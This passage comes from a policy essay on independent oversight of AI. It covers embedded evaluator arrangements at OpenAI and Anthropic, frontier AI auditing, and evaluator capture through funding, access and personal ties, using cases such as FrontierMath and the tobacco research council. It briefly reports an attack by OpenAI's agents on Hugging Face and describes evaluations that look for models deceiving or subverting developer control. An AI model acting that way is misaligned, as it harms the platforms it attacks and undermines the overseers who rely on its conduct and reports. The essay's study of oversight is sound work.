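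A hospital's managers might report the misunderstood accent, since it annoys patients and delays discharge. They are less likely to report the schedule, which may be doing what they bought it to do. Wells and Park argue that meeting technical benchmarks isn't enough, because tools also change who has power at work. They add that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools with no guidance on who is responsible for errors. The composite story and focus groups are good evidence that a board of managers and vendors would miss some of what nurses consider a failure. They can't show how common these problems are, and nurses with complaints may have been more eager to take part.

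At least four groups can claim to speak for a hospital:

- **Employers** sign the contracts and control the records, but they also worry about costs and lawsuits.
- **Professional bodies** can set standards of care across many hospitals, though they also protect their members' legal position and status.
- **Frontline workers** see the errors. Their unions may also want to discuss staffing and surveillance, which a vendor will say have nothing to do with safety.
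- **Patients** suffer the harm but usually see only their own care.

One representative can't always speak for a whole hospital, because the people in it may disagree. Suppose investigators want every AI scribe recording kept for 30 days so they can check whether a patient denied having chest pain. Doctors may welcome the evidence, but nurses may fear that managers will use the recordings to discipline them. Patients may not want anyone to keep the recordings, and the hospital's lawyers may prefer to delete them.

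The divisions also weaken Guston's argument that two opposed principals will keep each other honest. On a board of four vendors, four hospital managers, two frontline practitioners and two patients, the vendors and managers would together hold eight of the 12 votes. They could suppress a finding that embarrassed both the vendors and the managers who bought the product, even though the hospital side outnumbered the vendors eight to four. One safeguard would be to let any four members open an investigation and require nine to stop one. The practitioners and patients could then open an investigation together, and the vendors and managers could not stop it without persuading at least one of them.

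Managers should not choose the practitioners on the board. Nurses could elect them, or unions and professional bodies could nominate them. They would need paid time for the work and a written promise that their employer will not punish them for it. Other fields would need different seats. In news, a publisher, a reporter and a reader may disagree about AI-written headlines. At a utility, control-room engineers may distrust a forecasting tool that executives like because it saves money.

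### What developers now offer technical evaluators

Some AI developers have started to give a few of these powers to outside technical evaluators, but so far not to hospitals or other domain operators. In September 2026, after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Leaders of other large developers also called for embedded evaluators.

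More than 100 researchers and heads of organizations then signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with five demands:

1. **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control. AI developers do not own or govern them, have no other significant business with them and never make payment depend on the findings.
2. **Different viewpoints.** Each developer admits several organizations and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
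3. **Transparency.** Evaluators disclose their methods, access and terms, and can speak directly to the developer's board. They publish findings and evidence after a time-limited redaction process that protects only specified interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** Developers do not sue evaluators over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that will survive such conclusions.
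5. **Access.** Evaluators see what the developer's own senior risk assessors see, except for sensitive data about customers and other outsiders, and can talk to staff one to one.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. All four study how AI models behave or work internally. None runs a hospital, power grid or newsroom, or represents the people who work in one.

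Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published the terms of its work with OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce staff will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

| Term | AI Evaluator Forum's minimum | Transluce's terms at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal to that of highly privileged employees | A handful of models, with selected tests and records; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
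| Payment | None that depends on findings | None, though OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |
| Redactions | Time-limited and only for specified interests | OpenAI can request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What evaluators can publish | Findings and evidence | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Contact with the board | Prompt and unfiltered | A board committee receives the full report and can hear complaints directly |

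OpenAI also approves each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can publicly report which requests OpenAI refused and whether restrictions affected its conclusions. Disputes go first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so Transluce has nobody to appeal to outside OpenAI's structure.

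Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's publication terms with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

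The rule about employees would be a serious problem for a body that depends on what people notice at work. An engineer might tell a visiting nurse that the team had known about dropped negatives for months. Under Apollo's terms, the nurse could publish this only if the vendor confirmed it or the nurse found other proof.

EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported on December 4 that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI treated the pilot work as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo could complain publicly because it had negotiated the right to describe the pilot's limits. A body for hospitals should insist on the same right, since an honest vendor has very little to lose by granting it.

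Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make models safer, but it is a weaker check on OpenAI than an evaluation written for the public.

Anthropic's terms seem more generous. Сизов (2026) reports in the Ukrainian news article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers have received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic said it cannot veto publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether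 it considers a redaction justified.

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to regulators' practice of placing resident examiners in the largest banks. METR has similar access but not the same authority, because it is there at Anthropic's invitation, whereas a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave.

A nurse would more likely work with a developer through what OpenAI calls "subject-matter expert probing", one of its three forms of outside testing. Specialists try a model on real tasks from their field and give OpenAI structured comments, which it uses in its own assessment. They contribute knowledge that Apollo and Transluce lack, but this gives them none of the five powers.

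### The case for confidentiality and the reply to it

Developers have good reasons to keep some information secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information relevant to safety could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The company's solution is to show this information to evaluators, who then publish reasoned conclusions. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that, in its principles for outside assessors, OpenAI also asks for time to fix problems before publication. Software vendors already get similar time under coordinated disclosure.

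Two METR reports from November 2026 show how the compromise works in practice. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that redactions had happened and list the kinds of evidence affected. According to METR's notice, Anthropic has the right to redact any non-public information, which is broader than the narrow categories Anthropic had announced in October, though the notice and the announcement may refer to different agreements.

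METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders therefore learned that an informed evaluator doubted one of Anthropic's judgements, but they had to decide how far to trust METR because they could not check most of the important evidence themselves.

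Critics mostly accept that developers need some secrecy but object to how much of it they claim. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that OpenAI's pilots were very narrow in scope. She said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, who "help you find your blind spots", and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

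That reply is fair for a first attempt, but Altman had promised more. The benefits of better access are also limited. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on developers' decisions.

Secrecy is much harder to justify for a scribe than for the training of a frontier model. Competitors and attackers can do little with the fact that a product drops 4% of dictated negatives. The vendor's instructions to the model may be a trade secret, but investigators can read them in confidence and publish only that they caused the fault. Hospitals should have to meet the same standard. They can withhold a patient's identity, but they should not be allowed to conceal an error to avoid a lawsuit.

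Under a workable rule, either side could ask to remove evidence from a report, but neither could remove a conclusion. The report would mark each redaction with its category and whether it weakens the conclusion. Most redactions would expire, perhaps after a year, by which time the version evaluated is usually no longer in use.

### Auditing the developers, and the auditors

Negotiating each of these terms separately leaves evaluators in a weak position, because a developer can turn to someone less demanding. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard terms instead. It defines frontier AI auditing as qualified outsiders using non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims and to compare developers' practices with relevant standards. Auditors would examine the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions, not only the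 models it sells.

They define four levels of assurance. At the first, which they describe as the best practice in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more non-public information and take less on trust. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to audit at the third or fourth level. The levels would help a hospital interpret an audit, because "no serious problems found" means much less if the vendor chose all the documents.

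Several of the proposals would also suit a boundary organization. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and observe a waiting period before moving to or from an industry job. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence conclusions. Boards, and sometimes regulators, would receive the full report when the public version was redacted. An audit would lapse once its assumptions no longer held, for instance because the vendor had replaced the model.

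Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They model it on the US board that oversees public companies' auditors. Some of the paper's many authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain business from such a system, but this proposal would also subject those groups to more scrutiny.

Auditing would still leave practitioners with a small role. An auditor checks whether a developer's claims are true and whether it follows the relevant standards, so the auditor could miss a failure that neither covers. If a vendor claims only that its notes are 98% accurate by word count, an auditor could confirm the figure even if the scribe kept dropping "denies". Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits when they buy AI for fields such as health. A public hospital could also require that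 nurses and patients help write the claims the auditor will check.

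## How such bodies are captured and what protects them

Capture is a steady shift in a body's agenda or findings towards one party's interest and against the body's stated purpose. It can happen even under a well-written charter, and without bribery or bad intentions. An investigator who depends on a scribe vendor's engineers for data, and has come to like them, may sincerely give them the benefit of the doubt every time.

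### Telling capture from cooperation

A body that connects hospitals with vendors has to cooperate with both. If a vendor points out that investigators tested the wrong version, correcting the report changes the finding but makes it more accurate. Agreement is not evidence of capture either. METR may have agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low because the risk was in fact low. A fair body also doesn't have to decide half its cases for each side, because one side may be right more often.

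A blind review is a better test. Suppose outside reviewers re-examine 40 closed disputes over scribe errors without knowing the body's decisions. They find the vendor at fault in 20 and blameless in 20, and they disagree with the body on ten. If the body's mistakes were random, about five of the ten should have helped the vendor. If nine did, chance is a poor explanation, because a split at least as uneven as 9 to 1, in either direction, would happen by chance only about 2% of the time.

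A blind review cannot show which subjects the body avoided. To identify them, outsiders need a list of the proposed topics and the reasons for each refusal. They also need the original statement of purpose, because a party with enough influence can have the purpose rewritten.

### What an adverse finding can cost

Suppose a body has a budget of $6 million a year, half of it from one developer. Its director thinks an adverse finding would create a 30% chance of losing that half. The expected loss is

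0.30 × $3 million = $0.9 million,

or 15% of the budget. The developer doesn't have to threaten anyone, because the director can do this sum alone.

If there was already a 10% chance that the developer would leave after a favourable finding, an adverse finding adds only 20 percentage points, or $0.6 million in expected loss. But an average doesn't show the worst case, in which losing $3 million could mean dismissing half the staff.

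The table shows how other arrangements change the sum, keeping the 30% chance.

| Source of the $3 million | Money at risk | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| One developer, renewed every year | $3 million | $900,000 |
| One developer, in the first year of a five-year commitment | None for four years | None for four years |
| A pool of ten developers, if only the criticised one might leave | $300,000 | $90,000 |
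| A pool of ten developers, if all might leave together | $3 million | $900,000 |

A five-year funding commitment gives a developer's anger time to fade, but the pressure on the institution returns as renewal approaches. Pooling funds from several developers helps only if they don't act together.

The hospitals that pay the other half can offset some of the pressure to bury the finding. If there is a 20% chance that they discover it was buried and withdraw their $3 million, burying it costs $0.6 million on average, which reduces the net saving to $0.3 million. This is Guston's argument for two principals in money terms, and it fails if the hospitals cannot find out.

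*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a shared fund to which each large AI developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, so a company could not drop one it disliked. The paper cites as a warning the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud.

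Medical research provides broader evidence that funding affects conclusions. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. The usual measures of study quality did not explain the difference, though it may be partly because companies choose to test their more promising products.

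### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

A developer that funds a test can also gain access to it and get the evaluator to keep quiet about the funding. The research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI, in November 2024. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25%, while other models scored less than 2%. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. According to Fortune (2025), a contractor complained online that mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement, and Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised.

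Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the terms of the agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. It could see the questions and solutions for all of them except a planned set of 50, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement and received it shortly before the o3 launch. The contract did not stop Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and Epoch accepts that it should have done so systematically.

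Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and an OpenAI researcher, Nat McAleese, said the company had not used them to guide the development of o3. Outsiders could not check either statement. A developer can also gain from a test without training on it, by running many experimental versions of a model on it and keeping whatever raises the score.

The secrecy was a serious failure, but nobody has shown that OpenAI's money changed Epoch's findings. In April 2025, Epoch published its own result for the released version of o3, which scored only about 10%. OpenAI had demonstrated a different version that scored higher, so the gap doesn't prove cheating. Epoch's decision to publish suggests some independence, because a captured evaluator would have had good reason to withhold the lower score.

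Nurses who write test cases about dropped negatives should ask who will own the cases, who can see the answers and who is paying, and should get the replies in writing before starting work.

### The tobacco industry's research council

US cigarette makers ran a pooled research fund for more than forty years. In January 1954, after studies linked smoking to lung cancer, the companies announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which later became the Council for Tobacco Research, in newspapers across the country. They promised an advisory board of scientists "disinterested in the cigarette industry".

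The advisory board awarded grants to university scientists, who published respectable work. But much of it was about the general biology of cancer and other diseases rather than the effects of cigarettes, and the companies cited the continuing research as a sign that the link between smoking and disease was still in doubt. Their lawyers also selected some "special projects" outside the board's normal process. The council closed after the industry's 1998 settlement with US states. In 2006, a federal court found that the companies had used it as part of a long scheme to deceive the public about smoking.

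A blind review of the council's papers might have found little wrong with them, because most of the bias lay in the choice of research questions. Pooling contributions gave no protection, since every contributor wanted the same answer. The council may not have been captured in the strict sense, because the companies seem to have designed it this way from the start. An institute funded only by scribe vendors could behave similarly, publishing excellent studies of microphones and accents without ever measuring how often a scribe drops the word "denies".

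### The Farm Bureau and agricultural extension

The farmers who used US agricultural extension gained influence over it through county farm bureaus, which grew up alongside it in the 1910s. The bureaus organized farmers for extension agents to teach and often helped to pay for the service. Extension reached more people, and the bureaus gained members. The bureaus also formed a national lobby, so extension agents, who were public employees, were helping to build a private political organization. In 1954, the Department of Agriculture told its employees to stop accepting office space or pay from farm groups and to stop recruiting for them.

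Critics also objected to whom extension served. *Black Farmers and the Agricultural Cooperative Extension Service* (Whayne 1998) reports that extension was racially segregated from its inception. Jim Hightower's *Hard Tomatoes, Hard Times* (1972) charged that land-grant colleges and extension worked for agribusiness and large growers at the expense of small farmers and farm workers. Defenders could reply that the same research made food cheaper for everyone.

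McDowell argues in *Land-Grant Universities and Extension into the 21st Century* that farm interests still held extension "hostage" decades after the formal separation. Farmers were about 2% of the US population, but agriculture received around 40% of extension's resources, while natural resources received 5% and community development 6%. Congress created extension largely to teach agriculture and home economics, so these shares don't prove capture.

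McDowell's history of extension at Virginia Tech, where McDowell was a professor, is stronger evidence because it shows how the pressure worked. In 1967 the university extended the service to all its departments and to people outside farming. Some farmers objected, and in 1978 a state legislator took up their complaint. A later university president intended to widen the service further, but the Virginia Farm Bureau and other farm interests visited him before he arrived on campus. They told him they would support nothing he did unless he returned extension to the agriculture college. He did so in 1989. In 1995 the legislature told extension to give the highest priority to its original mission, "especially agriculture at the local level". The agriculture dean confirmed that extension's own agricultural agents had suggested the restriction, expecting more money for their work if other programmes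 lost theirs.

Elected legislators approved this, and farm groups could describe it as returning a public service to its proper job. But in 1998, the Farm Bureau asked to read a study of farm pollution before publication, and its lobbyist suggested that the bureau review all the department's policy publications. Although the department refused, its researchers revised the study, held seminars for worried parties and published about six months late. Their caution may have improved the study, but if only studies that displease farmers are scrutinized and delayed like this, researchers will learn to avoid such work.

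### Access and information

An evaluator that takes no money from developers still needs their permission to see anything confidential. The pressure this creates is harder to measure than the pressure from a grant, because no one publishes a list of the evaluators who were never invited. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the AI Evaluator Forum's 19-page independence standard cannot stop the prospect of future access from influencing a current evaluation.

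Access also restricts what evaluators can say. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) tells staff not to use non-public information when commenting on AI developers. It limits knowledge of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to them by codename. Developers would probably share much less without such rules. But a researcher who learned that a model was more dangerous than the public believed could not say so in an interview, and would have to rely on the agreed report.

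Even with good access, an evaluator may depend on one side to explain the evidence. METR found that much of what it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about how to combine it. The company's staff, who know the data best, can then influence an evaluator by explaining the interpretation that seems natural to them. The same could happen if a vendor's engineers explained every error log to a visiting nurse. A second specialist with no tie to the vendor should read the logs before hearing the engineers' explanation.

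### Jobs, donors and effective altruism

Many AI evaluators could earn more at the companies they assess. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, writes that METR competes directly with leading developers for staff, because judging the developers' safety arguments takes people who understand current research. An evaluator who might want a job at a developer has a reason to assess its models favorably.

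Bak-Coleman points out that, under the Forum's standard, evaluators state only whether their staff work for the developer or a competitor at the time of the evaluation. In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, the answer was "No" even though one evaluator was in talks with the company about a job. METR disclosed the talks, and its disclosures are Bak-Coleman's source. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months.

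Other critics focus on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Its donors have funded much of the work on catastrophic AI risks. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support supposedly independent evaluators, and staff who move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies had such links with a group called "Cleaner Futures". The essay is about this structure and whether the public will trust it, and doesn't show that any particular finding was wrong.

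Personal ties add to the concern. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that a lead outside investigator of the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR acknowledging that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to be a meaningful check on Anthropic, and that a financial auditor with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw.

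METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and that former employees of developers are well suited to evaluating models. METR has not accepted money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones, although companies give it substantial free use of their models. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest.

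The criticisms predict different biases. Friendships and job prospects would make evaluators too lenient, while a donor network worried about catastrophe might make them too alarmed. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, which only partly agreed with the company, doesn't clearly fit either prediction. Detecting a consistent bias would require a blind review of a larger set of findings.

Refusing developers' money can also leave an evaluator dependent on another funder. A donor that could end most of an evaluator's funding has influence even if it never asks for anything. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $50 million in donations with stated amounts, roughly $48 million of it from Coefficient Giving, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism. Epoch also lists paid work for OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2026 and invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. It says it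 requires editorial independence, and its disclosures help readers judge that for themselves.

These donors' interest in catastrophic risk also affects what evaluators study. METR's stated mission concerns catastrophic mistakes, so it isn't captured just because it ignores dropped negatives in medical notes. But a body that served hospitals would be captured if it relied on the same donors and slowly stopped investigating such errors.

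### The Coalition for Health AI

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US nonprofit with thousands of members, was accused of capture before it began its best-known project, a planned national network of about 30 "assurance labs" to test medical AI before hospitals bought it. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that founding health systems, including Duke, Mayo Clinic, Stanford and Johns Hopkins, pledged $1.25 million. Microsoft and Amazon were also founding members, and two senior federal health officials held nonvoting board seats until July 2024.

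Critics feared that large companies and hospitals would design tests to keep out new competitors. In a letter, AI Healthcare Working Group (2024) objected to the "cozy relationship" between officials and a coalition led by some of the country's largest holders of health data. Four Republican members of Congress warned that AI assurance labs would lead to regulatory capture, as Andrea Fox reports in *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs*. In October 2025, the deputy health secretary and the head of the Food and Drug Administration called the arrangement "regulatory outsourcing" in the Washington Examiner's *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*.

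CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, told Politico's Ruth Reader (2024) that smaller firms that wanted a say should join. About 1,800 organizations had signed up by then, including more than 600 health systems, and CHAI planned to charge smaller members less. Anderson later told Fierce Healthcare that CHAI was not a gatekeeper and had dealt with the government at the government's request.

A long membership list doesn't answer the objection, because a start-up can pay its dues and still have no vote on how a lab tests its product. The critics identified a real risk in the design, but they didn't show that CHAI served its largest members. The planned network of labs never opened, so it produced no results that could show bias. Anderson says CHAI dropped the idea early in 2025 because hospitals turned out to need more help with monitoring AI after buying it. Some critics also had interests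 of their own, since start-ups would have had to pass the tests.

### Capture by operators and governments

Microsoft and Amazon left CHAI after the officials' article. CHAI told Fierce Healthcare that it had lost no health systems, and it increasingly presents itself as a voice for health care providers. Providers need such a voice, but a body that speaks mainly for hospitals is badly placed to judge their disputes with vendors.

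Hospitals have reasons to hide their own errors or blame the software for them. Suppose a doctor says "left knee" when the patient's right knee hurts, and the hospital reports a scribe error. The recording would show that the doctor misspoke, but a body that hospitals controlled might never ask for it. It might also accept only the cases its members chose to submit, and so miss notes that the scribe got right and the doctor then changed wrongly. Investigators can guard against this by taking a random sample of notes, listening to the recordings before assigning blame, and publishing how many errors they attribute to each side.

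Governments can also influence these bodies. After elected officials criticized CHAI, two of its largest members left, although no new law had been passed. Officials are entitled to decide that a private group should not act as a regulator, but a group that depends on their goodwill may learn to avoid subjects they dislike. METR receives money from the UK's AI Security Institute and has a contract with the European AI Office. Public money reduces dependence on developers, but a government that wants its own country's AI companies to succeed could also prefer a reassuring report.

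### Which safeguards are worth having

Evidence on safeguards comes mostly from other fields and from single cases, so it is more useful for showing how a rule can fail than for measuring how well it works.

Disclosure is easy and necessary. FrontierMath shows that it has to come before people contribute their work, so a body should refuse any contract that prevents it from naming a funder. But disclosure doesn't remove the conflict of interest. A hospital that learns a vendor paid for a favourable report still doesn't know whether the report is right.

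Evaluators disagree about whether to accept developers' money. METR refuses it, while Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that Apollo generally asks the organizations it works for to pay a fair market price. Auditors in other industries also charge their clients, and payment lets an evaluator grow without waiting for donors. Apollo refuses payment that depends on results and removes anyone with a financial interest from the relevant evaluation. These rules prevent a developer from buying one result, but not from hiring a more lenient evaluator next time. A fund that chooses the evaluator addresses that problem more directly, as long as developers don't control the fund.

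Balanced funding, in which a regulator and the industry it regulates each pay half, has a better record than most safeguards. The Health Effects Institute is funded this way and has kept the support of both for decades. But one success is not enough to tell how often the arrangement would work elsewhere. Balanced funding also does little to protect practitioners and patients, who provide none of the money.

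Rules about past and future jobs are harder in a small field, because excluding everyone who worked for a developer in the past four years would remove many of the people who can understand its systems. As a compromise, US heart associations let an expert with a relevant commercial tie join the discussion but not vote on recommendations the tie affects, according to Bak-Coleman. Under a similar rule, a nurse who had advised a scribe vendor could explain how the product works but not grade its errors. Evaluators should also report job talks with a company at once and stop work on that company until the talks end.

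Koivula and Tlaie suggest rotating assessors after a set period, as the UK requires for auditors of listed companies. Rotation limits friendships and repeat business, but each new team will depend heavily on the developer's staff while it learns the company's systems. Replacing the lead investigator every few years while keeping some of the team would lose less knowledge.

The most useful safeguard is probably to recheck the findings themselves, because a check on one source of bias, such as funding, misses others, such as friendships or control of the agenda. Blind reviewers should recheck a random selection of cases, including ones that the body closed without a finding. If each review costs $2,000, reviewing 40 cases a year would cost $80,000, or 1.3% of a $6 million budget. A separate panel that includes practitioners and patients should examine the topics the body refused, because the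 tobacco council's bias would have been easiest to see in the topics it refused.

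## What is known about their influence

A body can avoid capture, publish accurate findings and still change nothing. Its staff will want to show funders that the work matters, and the easiest things to count are reports sent and meetings held. Neither count shows whether a reported fault has been fixed, such as an AI scribe dropping the word "denies" from clinical notes.

### Five levels of influence

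A finding about dropped negatives could influence a scribe vendor at any of five levels.

| Level | What happens | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Received | Someone at the vendor opens the report | A dated receipt from a named person or team |
| Acknowledged | The vendor confirms the fault or explains why it disagrees | A written reply that deals with the evidence |
| Changes a test | The vendor adds dictated negatives to the tests it runs before each release | The test itself, or confirmation from an embedded evaluator |
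| Changes a model or product | A new version drops fewer negatives | Held-out results for both versions, and a record of why the vendor made the change |
| Reduces harm in use | Fewer patients get the wrong care because of a missing "denies" | Audits of real notes and patients' outcomes, with a comparison group |

A finding can skip levels of influence. A vendor might repair the fault without replying, or hospitals might warn their staff, which could reduce harm without changing the product. Some influence produces no visible change. The Health Effects Institute's reanalysis of the air pollution studies mostly confirmed them, so its main effect may have been on how many people accepted the results.

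The hardest part of measuring influence is telling whether a report caused an improvement, because AI models improve anyway. If the vendor switches to a newer language model a month after receiving the report, the scribe may drop fewer negatives for reasons unrelated to the report. A large customer may also have complained, or the engineers may already have been working on a fix. A retest on held-out cases can show that the product improved, but not why. A report's influence can also be missed, since a vendor may use a finding and never mention it.

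Harm in use is hard to measure even when the cause is clear. Suppose a missing negative harms a patient once in every 1,000 notes, and a fix halves that rate. An evaluator would need about 47,000 notes from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. NASA likewise cannot count the accidents that aviation reports have prevented.

### The disputed returns to agricultural extension

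Economists have tried for decades to measure what agricultural extension achieves. They usually compare its cost with the value of the extra crops farmers grow, and report the result as an annual rate of return. In 2000, Julian Alston and colleagues reviewed these studies and found a median return to extension of roughly 60% a year. If farmers could reinvest the gains at that rate, $1 million would grow to about $12 billion in 20 years, which is a reason to be suspicious of the estimates.

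Jock Anderson and Gershon Feder, writing for the World Bank in 2004, explained why such returns are hard to establish. A farmer's harvest also depends on weather, prices, credit and advice from neighbours. Agents may visit the most capable farmers, who would have done well anyway. Anderson and Feder considered this difficulty a cause of extension's other problems. Managers who cannot see results tend to count visits instead, and politicians have little reason to defend a service whose benefits they cannot identify.

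The best-known dispute is about Kenya, which adopted a World Bank-supported system called training and visit in the early 1980s. Agents received regular training and visited selected farmers on a fixed timetable. Vishva Bindlish and Robert Evenson analysed a 1990 survey of farm households and estimated very high returns. Madhur Gautam and Jock Anderson re-examined the data in 1999, and after correcting errors and allowing for differences between regions, they could no longer establish a positive return.

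The regional adjustment matters because districts with many agents may also have good soil and reliable rain, so a comparison across districts could overstate the agents' effect on harvests. The High Plains study was open to a similar error. Adjusting for region removes this error, but it can also hide a real benefit if the number of agents hardly varies within each region. The reanalysis therefore shows that the original evidence was too weak to support its conclusion, not that Kenyan extension was useless.

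*Extension and Rural Development* (Alex, Byerlee and colleagues, 2004) summarises a workshop at which about 70 specialists considered 34 cases of reform. The participants noted many deficiencies in how extension programmes monitored and evaluated new approaches. Although published returns to extension were high, some of its funders were evidently unconvinced. Alex and colleagues write that a perception of poor performance was pushing governments to reconsider public extension.

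A study of hospitals and AI scribes could have the same flaw as the Kenyan study. Hospitals that join a boundary organization may already have careful staff and newer software, so their lower error rates would be weak evidence of the organization's influence.

### Legitimacy and the use of environmental research

Stephen Posner and colleagues asked in 2016 why only some research on ecosystem services (the benefits people receive from nature, such as the clean water a forest helps supply) influences policy. They compared a global sample of cases in which people had produced similar knowledge and applied it to decisions, then tested statistically which features predicted impact.

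Legitimacy, here meaning that people saw the knowledge as unbiased and representative of many points of view, was associated with impact more often than credibility or salience was. This suggests that a body studying AI scribes might gain more influence by adding nurses and patients to its panel than by adding another hundred test cases.

The evidence for this is correlational, however. People may remember a process as fair because they liked its outcome, or a government that was already willing to act may have run a more inclusive process. Credibility and salience may also have varied too little to predict much, if every project used a respected method and addressed a decision that officials cared about. Cash and colleagues' claim that information needs all three attributes could still be right.

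Posner and colleagues measured impact on decisions, and better decisions do not guarantee healthier forests. The equivalent evidence for AI would concern whether developers act on a finding, and would not show that patients come to less harm.

### Journalists who graded AI assistants

Public broadcasters have run one of the largest tests of AI by people who know the work. The BBC began in December 2024 by asking ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news. It published the results in February 2025, then worked on a second round with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes how 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested the same four assistants in 14 languages.

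The broadcasters designed the test, and their journalists graded the answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorializing, and whether they separated opinion from fact. Of 2,709 answers, 45% had at least one significant problem. Some mistakes were basic. For example, three of the assistants still named Francis as pope weeks after he died, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death.

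The international results can't be compared directly with the BBC's first round, but the BBC's own share of the second round can. The BBC/EBU report gives these figures:

| Answers with significant problems | December 2024 | May–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Context | 22% | 13% |
| Separating opinion from fact | 12% | 3% |

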